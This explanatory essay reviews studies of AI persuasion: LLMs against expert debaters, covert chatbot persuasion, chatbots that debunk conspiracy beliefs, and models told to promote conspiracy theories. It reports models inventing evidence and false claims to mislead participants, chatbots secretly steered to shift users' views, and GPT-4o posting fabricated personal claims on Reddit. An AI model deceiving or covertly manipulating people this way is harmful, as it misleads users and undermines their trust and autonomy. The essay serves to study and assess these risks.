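Asking a model for more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive, and the best strategy apparently depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information instruction to four newer models and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok slightly, but GPT-4.1 became less persuasive, shifting support by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without.

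### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The GPT-4 debates set a low standard for comparison because the human opponents were ordinary participants. Hölbling and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger opponents. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues.

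The table shows how far each group of humans moved people on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Background | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people (132) | Online crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected lay people (87) | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
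| Elite debaters (56) | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters (43) | Returning elite debaters, after practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | Staff of a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, they could also practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

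The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It still matched the debaters, who were among the world's best and had had weeks to prepare.

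This supports the information-density explanation but doesn't prove it, because the restriction changed the length, speed and content of replies at the same time. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05), so they can't rely on their own suspicion to protect them from a persuasive chatbot's false claims.

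In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The platform also blocked pasting, so the canvassers had to type every message during the conversation, whereas a professional using text messages could prepare replies in advance.

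Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

### When nobody pays people to listen

Researchers paid the people in these experiments to take part, and no rival was competing for their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if these models were superhuman persuaders, their effects should be visible, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. He sees no evidence of such effects. Linch, writing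 for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the modest real-world effects than to the experiments. He places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

The best reply is that chatbot companies already have people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a company could change what its chatbot argues for by editing its instructions. Such a change may be hard to see from outside. It was conspicuous in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, but a more careful operator could be subtler.

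There is also some evidence from people who weren't paid to take part. Linch describes an experiment in which Zurich researchers secretly posted comments by GPT-4o on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Their comments included lies, such as claims to be a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Such lying is manipulation by any of the definitions discussed so far, and experiments with ethical limits leave it out. But people go to this forum to have their opinions challenged, so the result doesn't show that AI can persuade people who aren't looking for an argument.

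Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the reply directly. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

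Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about one percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 with the open conversation. Since the open conversation worked so well, the participants weren't unusually hard to persuade.

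One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But when Velez and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect on people who received the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a conversation devoted to the subject. People also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

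This is the strongest evidence that laboratory results overstate political persuasion in everyday use, but other chatbots could be more persuasive than this one. The researchers deliberately kept it restrained and changed only its instructions, without the post-training that made models more persuasive in 2025. On the other hand, they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

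Covert persuasion also worked better when the conversation was already about the subject being promoted. In a separate test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present it favourably to some of them. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. People seldom talk to chatbots about politics but often ask them for help with a decision. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people were already choosing a book, so the chatbot could promote sponsored titles without changing the subject. Findings about politics may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot can influence what its users buy.

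## Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs, and into them

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of persuasion than basic income, because psychologists have often regarded belief in them as nearly immune to evidence. The usual explanation is that such a belief satisfies a need, such as certainty or control, and people who want to keep believing ignore the counterevidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had never heard evidence that addressed their own reasons. Believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, but a language model can respond to almost any detail they bring up.

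The two experiments covered 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated her confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The model then received her reasons and rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" her to drop the theory. In three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, it responded to the specific evidence she had given. A control group talked to the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs.

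In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7), about a fifth of its starting level. About 27% of the people who had discussed their theory ended up thinking it more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief also fell among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, but only by 5.8 points. The effect showed no sign of fading after two months, but the AI's influence on British policy views mostly disappeared over a longer period of five to ten months.

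A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims, taken from example conversations about 11 kinds of conspiracy theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants named a theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The conversation did not measurably lower their belief, but there were too few of these participants to draw a firm conclusion.

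Costello and colleagues concluded that many believers respond to evidence if it is good enough and addresses their reasons. They did not rule out that psychological needs also play a part. Paid survey participants probably include few people who organise their lives around a theory.

In 2026 *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. In September the researchers posted corrected files in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and belief still falls by about 20% and stays down for two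 months. The exact figures above come from the 2024 version and may change slightly. Most follow-up studies come from the same group, so outside replications matter. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes one critic of the journal's checks, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who reproduced the results with his students in two independent experiments.

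### Why the conversations work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two studies with 2,193 people that removed one possible cause of the persuasion at a time. Under the standard procedure, GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points. It did about as well when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate (11.9 points), told the model to inform rather than persuade (11.6), or made it keep its replies short (13.8). In the second study, a single tailored message from GPT-5.2 had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

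The effect clearly weakened only when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The model then used stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11, and belief fell by just 3.8 points. This fits the earlier findings on information density and is further evidence that emotional appeals add little. But the instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so it's unclear which matters most. The first study could reliably detect only differences of more than about half the full effect, so tone and format may still contribute something.

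Deference to a machine doesn't seem to be why people change their minds. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and found no difference between the groups. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by ten points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by five. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports that chatbots succeed with theories about health even though people see them as AI.

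The method also works on politically charged and recent theories. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reduced belief in fraud at the 2020 presidential election among 1,802 Republicans. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can counter theories that are still emerging.

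### Arguing for the theory instead

If apparent evidence is what persuades people, a chatbot might use it just as well to promote a false theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with confidence between 25 and 75 out of 100, and the model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In every experiment but the third, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

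The table shows how many points people's beliefs moved in the direction the model argued, and how many of its claims in favour of the theories were false.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
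| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for a conspiracy theory as when arguing against it. The standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards made no noticeable difference. The newer models in the fourth experiment changed people's beliefs more, but they also wrote about twice as much. Claude was at least as effective as Grok at promoting theories, though its share of false claims was half as large. This again suggests that chatbots don't persuade people mainly through false claims.

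People in the first experiment trusted AI more after either kind of conversation. Trust rose more among those the model had misled, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. The misled participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger and found it more informative and collaborative. One likely reason is that the model was agreeing with a suspicion they already had. The difference in trust was small, and in the second experiment it was not statistically significant. Costello and colleagues also report a pooled result in which the debunking model was rated higher, and they don't reconcile the two results.

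On average, then, arguing against a conspiracy theory changed beliefs no more than arguing for one, but it produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more after the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% after it argued in favour. The promoting model convinced many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking model persuaded a smaller number to abandon it.

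Debunking also had a larger effect than arguing for the theory on what people said they would share. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for the theory, it rose by no more than nine points with any model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

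The researchers then told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have misled them, and a model rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. Correction can reverse the effect, at least when it comes immediately from a model that has the full transcript and the first model's instructions. People misled by a chatbot outside an experiment would be unlikely to get such a correction.

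### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It still debunked theories about as well as before, but became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting them. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85%, it argued for the theory with mostly true claims and kept 64% of its earlier effect.

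GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any such instruction. The researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, but it tried to promote them in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 63% and refused in 16%. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to mislead. The other three models in that experiment complied at least 88% of the time.

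GPT-5.2's refusals matter more than the success of the accuracy instruction, because an operator who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out, so the developer has to build the resistance into the model. Tools that let users check claims may also help. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people put more trust in a chatbot when it was more conversational, even when it was wrong. Verification tools made them more sceptical.

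### Three conversations about the Moon landings

Suppose a woman is unsure whether NASA faked the Moon landings, because the flag in the pictures seems to wave even though the Moon has no air. One chatbot tells her that a rod along the top edge held the flag out, and that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over 50 years. This is rational persuasion. It doesn't depend on overwhelming her with technical detail, since short replies in *Just the Facts* worked as well as long ones.

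A second chatbot tells her that a cameraman confessed to filming the Moon landings in a studio, and quotes a laboratory report saying the Moon dust is fake. The chatbot made up both the confession and the report, so it is deceiving her, and deception is a form of manipulation.

A third chatbot says only true things. It says that NASA no longer has the original tapes of the first moonwalk, that the American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and that the sky in the astronauts' photographs has no stars. It doesn't mention that copies of the broadcast survive, or that a camera set for bright ground won't pick up stars. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

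An accuracy rule that checks claims one at a time would pass all three of the third chatbot's statements. The definition of manipulation is broader because it covers misrepresenting information, and El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among their mechanisms. But everyone who argues for something selects evidence. The first chatbot left out MK Ultra, which bears on its second argument because it shows that the American government can keep some secrets for years. That omission seems harmless because the case for the landings would still hold with MK Ultra included, whereas the third chatbot's case fails once the woman hears what it left out.

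That is a reasonable test, but whoever applies it has to know the subject well enough to judge what is missing. This is easy for the Moon landings but much harder when experts disagree, or when both options are defensible, as they were for the specialists in Anthropic's trial. A developer could replace the accuracy rule with a stricter one that forbids a model from arguing for conclusions that the evidence as a whole doesn't support. The model would then have to be right about the conclusion, and if it were confident but wrong, it might talk people out of believing the occasional conspiracy theory that is true.

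### Whose goal does the chatbot serve?

Even the accurate rebuttal serves a goal the woman didn't choose. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers decided which beliefs needed correcting and described the model to participants as a neutral AI. This objection is stronger outside the laboratory, where people may not have agreed to any conversation. Costello and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI accounts could reply to social media users who share conspiracy theories. A government could use the same accounts against beliefs that are merely inconvenient to it.

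Consent and disclosure can meet much of this objection. If the woman knows who runs the chatbot and that it will argue against her theory, and she agrees to talk to it, she is like someone who asks a sceptical friend for his best case. Disclosure seems to make the chatbot little less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 under the standard procedure. The difference could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with disclosure reducing the effect by up to six points.

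The DISARM labels weakened a manipulative chatbot's influence far more. The two warnings are too different to compare directly, but people who know a chatbot's aim may discount pressure more than they discount evidence, which would explain the difference.

Consent doesn't excuse everything that follows. The people Costello and colleagues misled had signed a form warning that information in the study might not be accurate, but a chatbot still deceived them by inventing evidence. Knowing the third chatbot's goal wouldn't tell the woman which facts it had left out either, though it would give her a reason to ask.
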